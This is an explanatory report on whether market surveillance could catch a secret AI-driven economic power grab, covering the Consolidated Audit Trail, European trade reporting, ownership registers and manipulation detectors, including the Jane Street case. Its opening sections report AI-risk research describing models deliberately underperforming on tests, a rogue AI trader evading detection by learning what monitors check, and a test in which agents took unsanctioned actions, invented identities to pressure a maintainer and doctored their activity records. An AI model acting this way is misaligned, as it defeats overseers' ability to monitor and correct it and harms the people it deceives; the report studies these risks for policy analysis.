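# Could market surveillance detect a hidden AI-driven economic power grab?

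## What a hidden economic power grab would mean, and what surveillance was built to find

Market surveillance is the monitoring of orders, trades and positions by exchanges, brokers and regulators to find misconduct, mostly market manipulation and insider trading, which are together called market abuse. Researchers on AI risk have described a different danger that might involve the same markets. A small group with an AI system far better than anyone else's could secretly use it to build up wealth and control. The people and software that look for market abuse might well miss this, because nobody designed their tools with such an actor in mind.

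The actor could be a few executives of an AI company, an investment fund, a government agency, or an AI system pursuing aims its developers never gave it. The grab is hidden if the actor conceals how capable the AI is, how large the gains are, or who is behind them. A company that openly sells a better product is not making a hidden power grab, however rich it becomes.

Trading profits are the simplest route. The actor makes money by trading shares, bonds, currencies or derivatives and forecasting prices better than its counterparties. It has to hide the source of this advantage.

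An actor could gain control by secretly acquiring shares, or contracts tied to shares, through companies and accounts that hide the beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately controls or profits from the holdings. Enough votes in enough companies would let the actor choose directors and steer decisions while the public saw only seemingly unrelated investors.

Market power is a firm's ability to hold prices above the competitive level or shut out rivals. An actor could gain it by using AI labour to out-produce competitors or by buying them up. Factories and sales are hard to hide, so an actor taking this route would mostly hide that the same people control apparently separate firms. The routes can support one another, since trading profits can pay for stakes in firms and those stakes can add up to market power, but they fall under different laws enforced by different offices.

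### Where the worry comes from

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, set out the political danger at length. Their subject is the seizure of a state by a handful of people, and one of the risk factors they describe bears directly on markets: a few people might gain exclusive access to capabilities that everybody else lacks. Their arithmetic for the size of the advantage is short. By 2030 the largest AI company might command about 10²³ computing operations a second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could therefore run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. (They think the upper end likelier. A range of four orders of magnitude is also a fair measure of how little anyone knows here.)

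Even a short lead might be a great advantage. The report cites Davidson's forecast of a 40% chance that, once AI has taken over AI research entirely, better software alone would bring the equivalent of three years' progress at recent rates in the first four months. The leaders of a project with such a lead could also hide how far ahead they were. When the report appeared, in April 2025, no rule required companies to publish the capabilities of models they used only in-house, and a model secretly loyal to its owners could deliberately do badly on tests.

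Outsiders have usually inferred AI progress from chip purchases and the use of computing power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains how an advance could happen without outsiders noticing. It starts from an estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so that after twelve months a developer needs a third of the computing power for the same result. Suppose an AI system triples that rate, to ninefold a year. The company would then make a normal year's progress in six months, because two threefold gains make a ninefold one, and it would need little new hardware. Such an acceleration "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". Some delay between building and release is already routine. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public. Disclosure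 duties apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), so the law does little to reveal what companies have built but not released.

Both of these larger works are mostly about coups and loss of control. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made the direct link to trading in a March 2026 social media post, quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026). He argued that financial markets would be, "almost by definition", the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI, and that selling access to it would pay less. He concluded that the first lab to build one would "almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could".

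The post is about fifty words long and describes an incentive without estimating how much the lab could earn. It also relies heavily on the phrase "by definition". An AI could surpass people at mathematics and programming and still be only slightly better at pricing shares than the combined judgement of everyone already trading them, and only that margin earns money. But if the margin is wide, the incentive is real. gentic.news infers that the earliest public trace of such a system might be one fund's persistent and unexplained success, which its owners could explain away for a long time.

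The remaining candidate is an AI system acting for itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole symposium of central bankers, Brunnermeier (2026) describes asymmetric understanding, in which AI agents can anticipate how people will respond but people cannot anticipate what the agents will do. Rogue traders such as Nick Leeson at Barings and Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale deceived their employers about their trading. Brunnermeier expects a rogue AI trader to escape detection more easily, because nobody can read its decision rule and nobody has fully specified its goals.

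There is some evidence that AI agents overstep their limits. Brunnermeier reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute, published in August 2026, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, a model invented false identities to pressure a software maintainer, then edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards, and no money was at stake. The test showed that a model can conceal its actions, but it did not show an AI secretly running a trading book for its own ends. Brunnermeier calls the policy analysis speculative and thinks AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh its dangers.

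### The objection that money is slow and conspicuous

Sceptics reply that a fortune is of little use until its owner spends it, and that spending involves other people. A large manufacturer needs engineers, suppliers, customers and years of trial and error. If someone ran one through false identities, on a scale that shifted a country's balance of power, many people would have the chance to notice.

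Trading also has limits. Profit beyond the market's general return comes at the expense of other traders, and large orders suffer from price impact, because buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. A trader who won too reliably would also run short of people to trade with, because the losers can leave. Brunnermeier expects less sophisticated investors to withdraw, or to move to venues that exclude AI traders, once they can no longer make sense of prices.

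Davidson and colleagues concede that building a significant military force today is slow and visible, and that others would stop a private army long before it could threaten the state. In their story of an industrial takeover, everyone can also see an AI company's economic power, but they don't realize in time how its owner will use it. The company raises trillions of dollars, builds factories and robots on a huge scale, and grows so dominant that the government tries to break it up. The chief executive orders the robots to make armed drones only after that.

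Stix and colleagues reply to the sceptic that visible power can still be hard to stop. Antitrust suits often take years, American law tolerates a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively, and legislatures seldom have the means to act against one named company. An executive can also obscure the extent of their holdings through subsidiaries, allies' firms and misleading accounts. Stix and colleagues add that AI workers would remove many of the human intermediaries who leave paper trails in ordinary corporate abuse. This weakens the sceptic's point about staff, but has less effect on the point about people outside the company, since sellers, lenders and customers would still be dealing with somebody.

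A company with an AI monopoly could also gain this power without committing a crime, by growing faster than the rest of the economy until it had bought most of what there was to buy. Davidson and colleagues call this "outgrowing the state", but they leave it out of their analysis and make no claim about how plausible it is.

The objection is strong against the idea that a group could dominate an economy without anyone knowing it was rich. It is much weaker if people see the money but misjudge its source, or see the companies but don't know they have one owner. People have kept smaller secrets like these without AI. Journalists, rivals and tax inspectors would have time to piece things together if the advantage grew over decades, but they may be too late to make a difference if most of it arrives within a year or two.

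### What the watchers look for

Market manipulation means trading or spreading information to create a false price or a false impression of supply and demand. In a "pump and dump", for example, someone buys an obscure share, promotes it with invented news, and sells to the people who believed it. Insider trading means trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty or a legal ban. A typical example is a lawyer who works on a takeover and buys the target's shares before the announcement. Both offences are defined by what the trader did, so a manipulator whose scheme loses money has still broken the law.

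Exchanges, brokers and regulators share the work, and each has a partial view. An exchange sees every order on its own venue but may know only which broker sent it. The broker should know who the client is but sees only the business the client sends through it. Regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission in the United States and the Financial Conduct Authority in Britain, are further from daily trading, but they can demand records from everyone and compel people to answer questions. American regulators also have the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in American shares and options across all venues.

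No team of people could read all those orders, so software checks them first. It raises an alert when trading matches a suspicious pattern or crosses a threshold. For example, an account might cancel nearly all of its large orders, or buy heavily into a company for the first time two days before a takeover bid. An analyst then examines the alert and either closes it or passes it on.

Most alerts are false positives because abuse is rare. If, for example, 100 of a million accounts are engaged in abuse, and the software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 9,999 innocent accounts. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is then a real case, even though the software is right about 99% of the accounts it checks. Surveillance teams therefore build alerts around patterns they already know to be abusive, because a looser definition of "odd" would produce more alerts than analysts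 could review. As a result, an unfamiliar strategy may raise no alert at all.

Brunnermeier expects regulators with AI to monitor markets at a scale and speed that no human examiner could match. But in the same paper, he warns that AI agents in the market could learn which transactions attract scrutiny and which variables the authorities' models leave out.

### Forbidden conduct and lawful success

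An investor who consistently forecasts prices better than everyone else from public accounts, weather reports and shipping data breaks no law, even if the investor is a machine. The recitals of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation state that research and estimates based on public data are not in themselves inside information. American law reaches a similar result because liability depends on whether the trader breached a duty. Lawmakers have good reason to let investors profit from skill, since prices would carry little information if nobody could profit from research.

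Whether an AI company's trade is legal might depend on how its model made a prediction. Suppose the model predicts a merger because a client's bankers pasted confidential drafts into it, and the company buys the target's shares. That looks like insider trading. Now suppose the model makes the same prediction from public filings and job advertisements, and the company buys the same shares on the same day at the same price. The exchange's records would be identical in both cases, because the difference lies inside the company's computers. If nobody can explain how the model made its prediction, an honest company may struggle to prove its innocence, and a dishonest one can use the lack of an explanation as an excuse.

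Manipulation raises a related difficulty because, as Brunnermeier notes, trading algorithms might come to move prices together without communication or explicit intent. This would harm the market as a conspiracy would, but investigators would find no one who had conspired.

Ownership and merger rules, by contrast, apply without any suspicion of wrongdoing. A shareholder generally has to report a stake once it passes a certain size, and companies have to notify the authorities of a merger if the deal is large enough. The authorities therefore examine power itself under these rules, provided they learn who the owner is.

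A power grab carried out through trading would mostly fall outside what market surveillance was built to find. Exceptional profits often prompt an inquiry, but the inquiry ends once the trader shows a lawful source for them. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is the best-known case of a fund that beat the market for decades by statistical forecasting, and its famous returns were not grounds for prosecution. A regulator could notice a superhuman trader's profits in the first month, check every trade for manipulation and inside information, find neither, and correctly close the case.

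## Trading records and the identity behind an account

Before a regulator can notice a trader's profits, it has to know which trades belong to that trader. Someone with thirty accounts at a dozen brokers looks like many separate traders until somebody links the accounts. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail does most of this linking for shares and options, far better than any earlier system. However, it no longer collects names, and it can identify a company without identifying its owner.

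### Following one order

For decades, American regulators who wanted to know who had bought a share sent brokers a questionnaire printed on blue paper. An electronic version replaced it in the late 1980s, and people in the industry still call it the blue sheets. Blue sheets list only completed trades. To see orders as well, officials had to combine records that exchanges kept in different formats, which was slow and produced errors. In May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, and officials needed months to work out who had been selling. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) later that May. Its Rule 613, adopted in 2012, required the exchanges to build the database, and they reported it complete in July 2024.

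The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the CAT follows an order. Suppose a customer tells a broker to buy 50,000 shares. The broker records the time, the size, any price limit and a code for the account. It sends an order for 20,000 shares to an exchange and passes the other 30,000 to a second broker, which tries another venue, changes the price and cancels whatever it can't fill. Each firm reports its own steps under its own order numbers. The CAT's operator, a subsidiary of the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, then matches the number on each outgoing order with the number on the corresponding incoming one and gives the whole chain a single identifier, so a regulator can follow the order from the customer's instruction to every trade, change and cancellation.

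The CAT does not work in real time. Firms report by eight o'clock the next morning, and regulators can see the raw data a day after that. Firms have until the third day to correct mistakes, and the corrected, linked version is due on the sixth. A six-day delay would hardly matter if an actor spent a year building up wealth, but if the damage happened in one afternoon, the CAT would help only with the investigation afterwards.

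The record also has gaps. Brokers often combine several customers' orders into one larger order, and some handle the customer side and the market side on unconnected systems. The SEC has excused these firms from linking the two sides until January 2028. Since March 2026, exchanges have been allowed to delete CAT data after three years. Brokers must keep many of their own records for six years, so an investigator looking back more than three years would have to return to the blue sheets.

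### From a tax number to an anonymous code

The CAT uses an identifier that is the same at every broker to connect a customer's accounts. For an American this is the social security number, and for an American company it is usually the employer identification number, a tax number that a firm can have even if it has no employees. The system transforms social security numbers twice to avoid storing them.

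The broker performs the first transformation with a hash, a formula that always turns the same input into the same code and that nobody can simply run in reverse. It sends the code to an isolated part of the CAT, separately from everything else it reports. That subsystem transforms the code again to produce the CAT customer identifier, which the broker never learns. Because all brokers use the same formula, five brokers with the same customer produce the same intermediate code, and the customer gets one identifier.

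The Financial Information Forum, an industry group whose members include brokers and exchanges, objected to storing the intermediate codes and wanted the CAT to discard each one after use. A thief who stole the codes could run the formula on all billion possible nine-digit numbers and look for matches. The exchanges answered that without the old codes, they couldn't tell whether a newly reported one belonged to an existing customer, so the system would keep issuing new identifiers to the same people. The SEC sided with the exchanges in its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), noting that very few staff can enter the subsystem, and only temporarily. A modern computer can hash a billion numbers very quickly, so the codes are protected far more by restricted access to the database than by the formula.

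A regulator who sees suspicious trading under one identifier has to ask brokers for the name. The CAT lists the account codes attached to the identifier, and the regulator sends each code to the broker it belongs to, who looks up the account holder. The blue sheets contain names, addresses and tax numbers, and firms normally have ten business days to supply them, but they are awkward to use for this because they lack both the account codes and the customer identifiers. The SEC has urged the exchanges to build an electronic system that would accept an account code and return a name. In March 2026 FINRA was still considering how to develop one.

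Finding a known person's trades is easier than finding the person behind a trade. Authorised staff who have a suspect's tax number can use it to find the customer's identifier and pull up their share and option trading across all brokers. The CAT therefore helps most when an investigator already suspects someone. An investigator who has only an odd trading pattern has to write to the brokers for names, and will do so only if the pattern seems worth pursuing.

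### The decision to stop collecting names

Under the original plan, the CAT would have held social security numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth. The SEC dropped the social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most Americans. The January 2026 order extended this to everyone else, including foreigners and companies, and ended the reporting of employer identification numbers as a separate field. It also told the operator to delete the details already in store. (Employer numbers went partly because they have as many digits as social security numbers, so a careless broker could put one in the other's place. Companies still get an identifier derived from the employer number, and regulators can still search by it.)

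Opponents of the old system mainly feared hackers and the government. The American Securities Association called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports this remark and adds that a lapse with sensitive data at the SEC had strengthened calls to remove investors' details. The association argues that collecting those details violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state. Some members of another trade group, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), worry even about the anonymous identifier, because an official who learned whose it is could follow that person's trading indefinitely without any evidence of wrongdoing.

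These fears matter here because some of the people who might attempt a power grab work for governments. The SEC's concept release asks how to stop an insider from using the CAT to target somebody out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". A full record of who traded what would be useful for intimidating rivals. It would also help a trader with a strong AI system by showing how everyone else behaves. Removing the names makes the database less dangerous if such people obtain it, but the orders would still be worth stealing.

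The reform mostly slows ordinary investigations. It kept the anonymous identifier, so regulators can still see that accounts at different brokers belong to the same customer. The SEC concedes that its staff still need names for examinations and enforcement, and will have to rely more on blue sheets and individual requests to get them.

The loss is greater when separate customers may be acting together. The CAT used to hold companies' addresses and the names of people authorised to trade for them, so in principle an analyst could have searched for companies that shared an address or a trader. It is unclear from the published debate how often anyone did this. Now the analyst would have to get the details from each broker first.

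Other identifiers fill only part of the gap. Many companies active in finance have a legal entity identifier, a twenty-character code listed in a public directory. But of the 4,243,672 American legal entities the exchanges counted among the CAT's customers, 37,627 had one, or about 0.9%. Of 143,793 foreign entities, three-quarters had neither that code nor an American employer number. The SEC also acknowledges that a foreign customer may use different government documents at different brokers and so end up with several CAT identifiers. In January 2026 the SEC chose to keep special numbers for large traders in the reported data, partly because they might help identify companies whose names were no longer in the system. In March it approved cost-saving changes that removed those numbers too.

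### Who pays for the database, and who runs it

Cost has driven these reforms as much as privacy concerns have. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million. The plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but there were 154 trillion in 2024. Much of the growth comes from options quotes, which computers revise constantly. On a typical day, the options markets published 8.8 billion quotes in January 2017 and about 244 billion in March 2025.

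In April 2026 the SEC opened the whole arrangement to discussion, including whether it needed the CAT at all. FINRA (2026) defended the CAT as essential to oversight but asked the SEC to learn from the past sixteen years. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, blamed the funding model for cost overruns and legal uncertainty. SIFMA, the brokers' association, complained of "insular decision making" in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* and asked for public funding. Brokers help pay for the CAT but have had no vote on the committee that runs it.

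On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, take over the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations, and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data, but to the SEC or a contractor it chose. Firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, because establishing which order came first requires accurate clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the public can comment until January 25, 2027, and that supporters of public funding had included the trading firm Citadel and the exchange groups Nasdaq and Cboe.

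The rule as proposed would change little about what investigators can see, but it would change who could weaken the system. The exchanges now set the system's budget, and the trading firms they supervise are also their customers. Under the proposal, Congress would set the budget, so an actor with a great deal of money and political influence would have a reason to lobby Congress over it.

### Names with the trades in Europe

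The European Union made nearly the opposite choice. Under its Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, an investment firm that executes a trade must report it to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. For an individual client, the report includes a name, a date of birth and a national identifier such as a passport or tax number. For a company, it includes the legal entity identifier, and a firm may not carry out a reportable trade for a company that lacks one. If a portfolio manager or someone with a power of attorney decided on the trade for the client, the report also identifies that person or firm.

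Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. In November 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority proposed cutting the number of fields in each report from 65 to 52.

A British or French official can therefore read the name behind a suspicious trade the next day, while an American official has to write to the broker. But the European reports cover only completed trades. Exchanges and firms keep the order records and hand them over on request, so tracing a cancelled order across several venues takes more work than it does with the CAT. The European reports do cover a wider range of instruments, including many bonds and derivatives as well as shares. They also give governments the national identifiers of millions of investors, which the American critics wanted to avoid.

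When an investment firm trades for itself or manages a client's money, one field in the European reports must identify who made the investment decision inside the firm. If a program made it, the firm enters a code of its own choosing for that algorithm. An official can see that algorithm 17 at a certain bank bought the shares, but not whether algorithm 17 is a ten-line script or the world's most capable AI. If the client ran the program and only sent orders to the broker, the field contains no information about the program.

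Under the Market Abuse Regulation, European and British brokers and exchanges must also send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay when they reasonably suspect manipulation or insider trading. Attempts count too, so an order that never led to a trade can be enough to require a report. American brokers send suspicious activity reports to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), generally when a transaction involves at least $5,000, and SEC staff can use those reports.

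Brokers' reports of suspicious activity can contain information that trading databases do not record. A broker may know that two supposedly unrelated clients share an office, or that a client with a modest declared income suddenly has fifty million dollars to invest. But brokers are required to report only when they suspect abuse or some other crime, so they do not have to report a client's lawful success.

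### Markets the CAT leaves out

The CAT covers only listed shares and options, and shares that trade over the counter. Evidence of trading in anything else is found elsewhere.

| Market | Main records | What they reveal about identity |
|---|---|---|
| American bonds | Dealers' trade reports to FINRA or the municipal bond regulator | Customers' names, through the blue sheets |
| American futures | Exchange records and large-position reports to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | The owners and controllers of large accounts |
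| Swaps | Reports to regulated data repositories | Usually a legal entity identifier for each side |
| Currencies for immediate delivery | Records of banks and trading platforms | What the bank or platform knows about its client |
| Cryptocurrencies | Records of crypto exchanges, and public blockchains | Names at the exchange, but only addresses on the blockchain |
| Foreign shares and derivatives | Records of foreign exchanges and regulators | Varies by country |

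Currency trading is the gap that matters most for somebody with a very large sum to invest. The Bank for International Settlements put global turnover at about $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025. Around a third of that was for immediate delivery, and no American database collects those trades the way the CAT collects share orders. Currency forwards and swaps do go to the data repositories. Crypto is a smaller market, and anyone can follow money on a public blockchain from address to address. Finding out who owns an address is harder, and investigators usually rely on an exchange where the owner once turned coins into dollars.

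Someone also has to combine records from separate databases. The CAT's anonymous identifier doesn't appear in futures or swap reports, so a trader who buys both shares and futures has different codes in different databases. Legal entity identifiers, which companies large enough to trade swaps generally have, could link some of these records. For foreign markets, the SEC can ask its counterparts for help under an agreement that well over a hundred regulators have signed. Such a request starts with a suspicion about particular trades, so it is a poor way to discover a scheme that no one has noticed yet.

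### Ten companies with one owner

Suppose one woman owns ten companies formed in the United States, each with its own employer identification number. Together the companies hold 25 accounts at six brokers. On the same day, each company buys 300,000 shares of a manufacturer at $20 a share, for a total of three million shares and $60 million.

The brokers report the orders under 25 account codes. The CAT derives ten identifiers from the ten employer numbers and attaches each account to the right one, even when a company has used three brokers. This automatically groups the 25 accounts into ten customers. The database normally can't link those customers to a common owner, because their employer numbers don't indicate one.

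There may be an exception, because the CAT's definition of a customer also includes anyone from whom a broker may take instructions for the account. If the brokers report the woman in that role, her identifier could tie several of the companies together. But this depends on who gives the instructions, since the system records authority to trade rather than ownership.

A separate rule should bring her to the SEC's attention. Anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million in a day, including through companies they control, must register as a large trader. Her ten companies together exceed the limit, although each is well below it, so she breaks the law if she doesn't register. Brokers must watch for unregistered large traders, but each has to consider only the trades it handles. The Financial Information Forum calls this monitoring ineffective for that reason, and suggests that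 the SEC look for heavy traders in the CAT instead. That would work well for one company with accounts at six brokers, but it would still treat her ten companies as ten customers. The SEC is also asking whether to raise the daily limits to ten million shares or $100 million. If it did, she would not have to register for this trade.

An analyst could still notice that the ten companies behave alike, though one day's trading wouldn't be enough. If 5,000 companies bought the same popular share that day, there would be about 12.5 million pairs of companies to compare, and most of the similarities would be accidental. It would be hard to explain as coincidence if the same ten bought and sold the same obscure shares together on fifty days out of sixty. But someone would have to run that comparison, and they might see no reason to from the trades alone.

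Once an investigator suspects a link, ordinary paperwork may settle the question quickly. Since 2018 a Treasury rule has required American brokers to identify, for most corporate clients, every individual who owns at least a quarter of the company and one person who controls it. The investigator asks the six brokers about the 25 accounts. If the woman told the brokers the truth, their files will name her ten times. If the files name other people, the investigator uses bank records, emails and testimony to find out who supplied the money and who received the profits. This takes time and human judgement, and its speed depends on agency staffing.

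The brothers Sam and Charles Wyly show how long such an arrangement can last without advanced AI. They sat on the boards of several American companies and traded those companies' shares through trusts and subsidiaries in the Isle of Man and the Cayman Islands. When the SEC sued them in 2010, it alleged that the scheme had run for 13 years and produced more than $550 million in undisclosed gains. A jury found against them in 2014. The CAT did not exist when they were trading, but a customer identifier would probably have led only to the offshore entities. The dispute was about who controlled those entities, and the evidence was in the trusts' papers and in how their managers responded to the brothers' recommendations.

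### Registers of owners

A register of beneficial owners could shorten this work. The investigator could look up the companies in one place instead of asking six brokers what each client had told them. Such registers usually list anyone who owns about a quarter or more of a company or controls it by other means. They were designed mainly to combat money laundering and tax evasion, and they are not automatically linked to trading records.

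Britain has had a public register of company owners since 2016, and anyone can search it for free. For years its main weakness was that the registrar, Companies House, accepted most filings without checking them. In 2024 Companies House gained the power to question and reject filings, and compulsory identity checks for new directors and owners began in November 2025. These checks make it harder to invent an owner, but they are less effective against a real person who lends his name to someone else, because his passport is genuine.

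The European Union once required its members to open their registers of company owners to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement as too great an intrusion on owners' privacy, and several countries closed public access within days. A 2024 directive restores access for people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaigners investigating financial crime. Police and tax authorities kept their access throughout, so the ruling mostly hurt outsiders, who have often been the first to connect companies that officials had no reason to compare.

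The United States passed its own law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021. Reporting began in 2024, and FinCEN expected about 32 million existing companies to file. Each had to name anyone who owned at least a quarter of it or had substantial control over it, and give each person's birth date, address and identity document number. The register would not have been public, but federal investigators could have used it to find the person behind a shell company.

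In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens or domestic companies. Later that month FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to report, and they no longer had to name American owners. The Treasury justified the change as relief for small businesses, most of which have obvious owners and nothing to hide. Millions of them had indeed faced a new form and the threat of penalties. But the exemption also covers shell companies. It would cover all ten companies in the example, so the investigator would have to go back to the brokers and ask who their clients were.

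## How price manipulation is detected, and what learning algorithms change

After finding an account's owner, an investigator still has to show that the trading was abusive. This is hard with market manipulation because manipulators place the same kinds of orders as other traders. A bid for 5,000 shares looks the same whether the bidder wants the shares or only wants others to think so. Surveillance software therefore looks for combinations of orders, prices and positions that make little sense unless the trader meant to move the price.

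### The traces of a pushed price

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. A trader who wants to sell 500 shares might enter bids for 20,000 just below the current price. Other traders mistake these for real demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer sells them the 500 shares at the higher price, then cancels the large bids. Over many repetitions, this leaves a record of large orders on one side that almost never trade and small orders on the other that often do.

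Such a record helped convict Michael Coscia, a New Jersey futures trader, in the first American criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders had traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones. A high cancellation rate would have been much weaker evidence, because the computers that quote prices all day cancel nearly all their orders as the market moves.

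A pattern of manipulation can be present in trading records for years before anyone recognises it. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, was spoofing American share-index futures on the day in May 2010 when American prices collapsed. The authorities did not charge him until April 2015, after a private trader replayed that day's order data and reported the pattern to the CFTC.

Marking the close means trading in the last minutes or seconds of the day to move the closing price. Funds use that price to value their holdings, and many derivatives pay out according to it, so a small change can be worth a lot to someone holding the right contract. A price pushed up this way tends to fall back, whereas a rise on real news usually lasts overnight. Detectors therefore compare a share's return in the final minutes with its normal movement at that hour, and check whether the next morning reverses it. If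 a share normally moves 0.2% in the last 15 minutes, a 2% rise that disappears by ten the next morning is worth investigating, especially if one account did most of the buying. In 2014 the trading firm Athena Capital Research paid $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had used an algorithm to mark the close. Its orders had often made up more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected shares in the seconds before the close.

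Cross-market manipulation moves a price in one market to profit from a position in another. Pushing up an index by buying its shares normally loses money, because the buying raises the price the trader pays and the later selling lowers the price the trader receives. The scheme is profitable only if a derivative position gains more than the shares lose. A trader might lose $1 million on shares and make $12 million on options. The signs are a derivative position much larger than the share trades and repeated losses on the shares that the trader seems willing to accept. To a surveillance team that watches only the share market, the trades would look like unskilled buying.

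### The Jane Street case in India

The largest alleged case of cross-market manipulation involves Jane Street, a New York firm that trades its owners' money. It traded options on the Bank Nifty, an index of a dozen Indian bank shares. On days when these options expired, trading in them could be several hundred times as large as trading in the shares.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) set out its allegations in an interim order on July 3, 2025. Its main example is January 17, 2024, when the index opened sharply lower after disappointing results at a large bank. SEBI alleges that Jane Street spent the morning buying bank shares and futures worth 43.7 billion rupees, or about $525 million, which pushed the index back up. At the same time, it built an options position that would gain if the index fell, equivalent to about $3.9 billion of shares, or 7.3 times what it had bought.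 Shortly before noon, the firm began selling the shares and futures, and the index sank for the rest of the day. SEBI calculates that Jane Street lost about $7 million on the shares and futures and made about $88 million on the options.

SEBI barred Jane Street from India's securities markets and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million) in allegedly unlawful gains. That is about an eighth of the $4.3 billion that SEBI says the firm earned in India between January 2023 and March 2025. The rest came from trading that the order did not identify as manipulation.

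SEBI says its inquiry started from press reports. In April 2024 newspapers covered a New York lawsuit in which Jane Street accused a rival, Millennium, of taking a valuable trading strategy. The hearings revealed that the strategy involved Indian options. Indian newspapers have also credited a fund manager in the United Arab Emirates with warning SEBI. SEBI asked the National Stock Exchange to examine the trades, and in February 2025 the exchange sent Jane Street a letter of caution. SEBI alleges that the firm continued the trades in May. SEBI issued its order about 15 months after the press reports and two and a half years after the start of the period under review.

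Jane Street called its trades "basic index arbitrage". By its account, option prices implied a different value for the index than share prices did, so it bought whichever was cheaper and sold the other. Such trading is common, and it is useful because it brings the two prices together. SEBI's response rests mainly on the 7.3-to-1 ratio between the two sides of the trade, which an arbitrageur normally keeps about equal.

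The firm's lawyers also told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2026 that earlier surveillance reports by SEBI and the exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). If the lawyers described those reports correctly, professional surveillance staff examined the trades and reached a different conclusion from the official who signed the order.

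Jane Street deposited the money in July 2025, SEBI then lifted the ban, and the firm appealed that September. A year later it was still contesting the facts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). It also wants SEBI's order logs and details of its trading counterparties to prepare its defence. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal heard this request on October 21, 2026, and postponed its decision. Nobody had yet ruled on whether the trading was manipulation.

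SEBI has also acted against much smaller traders. In September 2026 it accused two related firms of using alternating futures trades to distort prices and profit from options on less liquid shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). If the allegation is true, traders can use this method without a Wall Street firm's money or computers.

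### Thresholds, trained detectors and the shortage of known cases

The simplest detectors are thresholds, which exchanges and brokers tune to their own order data and rarely publish. *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) describes an open system that also uses thresholds, but with only public data. It scores each share by how far its returns, volatility and public attention differ from that share's history. A suspicious period starts when the score rises above a high threshold and ends only when it falls below a lower one, so a score hovering around the high threshold doesn't set off repeated alerts.

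Neela ran the system on 24 much-discussed shares for 2024, and it flagged 233 suspicious periods, nearly ten per share. Some of these may have been manipulation, but a popular share's price also jumps when the company reports good results or a celebrity mentions it. Neela presents the output as a list for analysts to check and doesn't estimate how much of it was abuse.

A machine-learning detector can learn to recognize manipulation by itself if its developer has many known cases and many innocent days to compare. Known cases are scarce because regulators prosecute few manipulators, and their published documents often omit exact dates and times. Innocent days are also hard to identify, since a day that appears in no prosecution may still have involved undetected abuse. Many researchers therefore invent cases and insert them into real or simulated data. A detector that does well on such a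 test may have learned to recognize only the kinds of manipulation the researchers imagined.

The alternative is an anomaly detector, which learns what ordinary trading looks like and flags whatever differs from it. It can be trained without known cases of manipulation, but its developers still need some to test whether it works, because otherwise they can't tell correct alerts from false ones.

### A test against the regulator's own dates

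Researchers rarely get exact dates for alleged manipulation, but SEBI's order against Jane Street identifies 18 days of it in Bank Nifty options. On 15 of them, SEBI alleges the push and reversal seen on January 17. On the other three, it alleges marking the close, with sustained selling pressure through the last hour. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, August 2026) used these dates to test seven detectors.

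Chen and Hybinette used minute-by-minute prices of the index and its options from 2022 to 2024. The detectors measured each option's price, the volatility it implied, and how quickly the option's delta was changing. Delta is the amount an option's price moves when the index moves by one point. It changes quickly when someone pushes the index up and again when they let it fall, which produces two spikes in its rate of change. Hourly averages would flatten a ten-minute spike almost completely.

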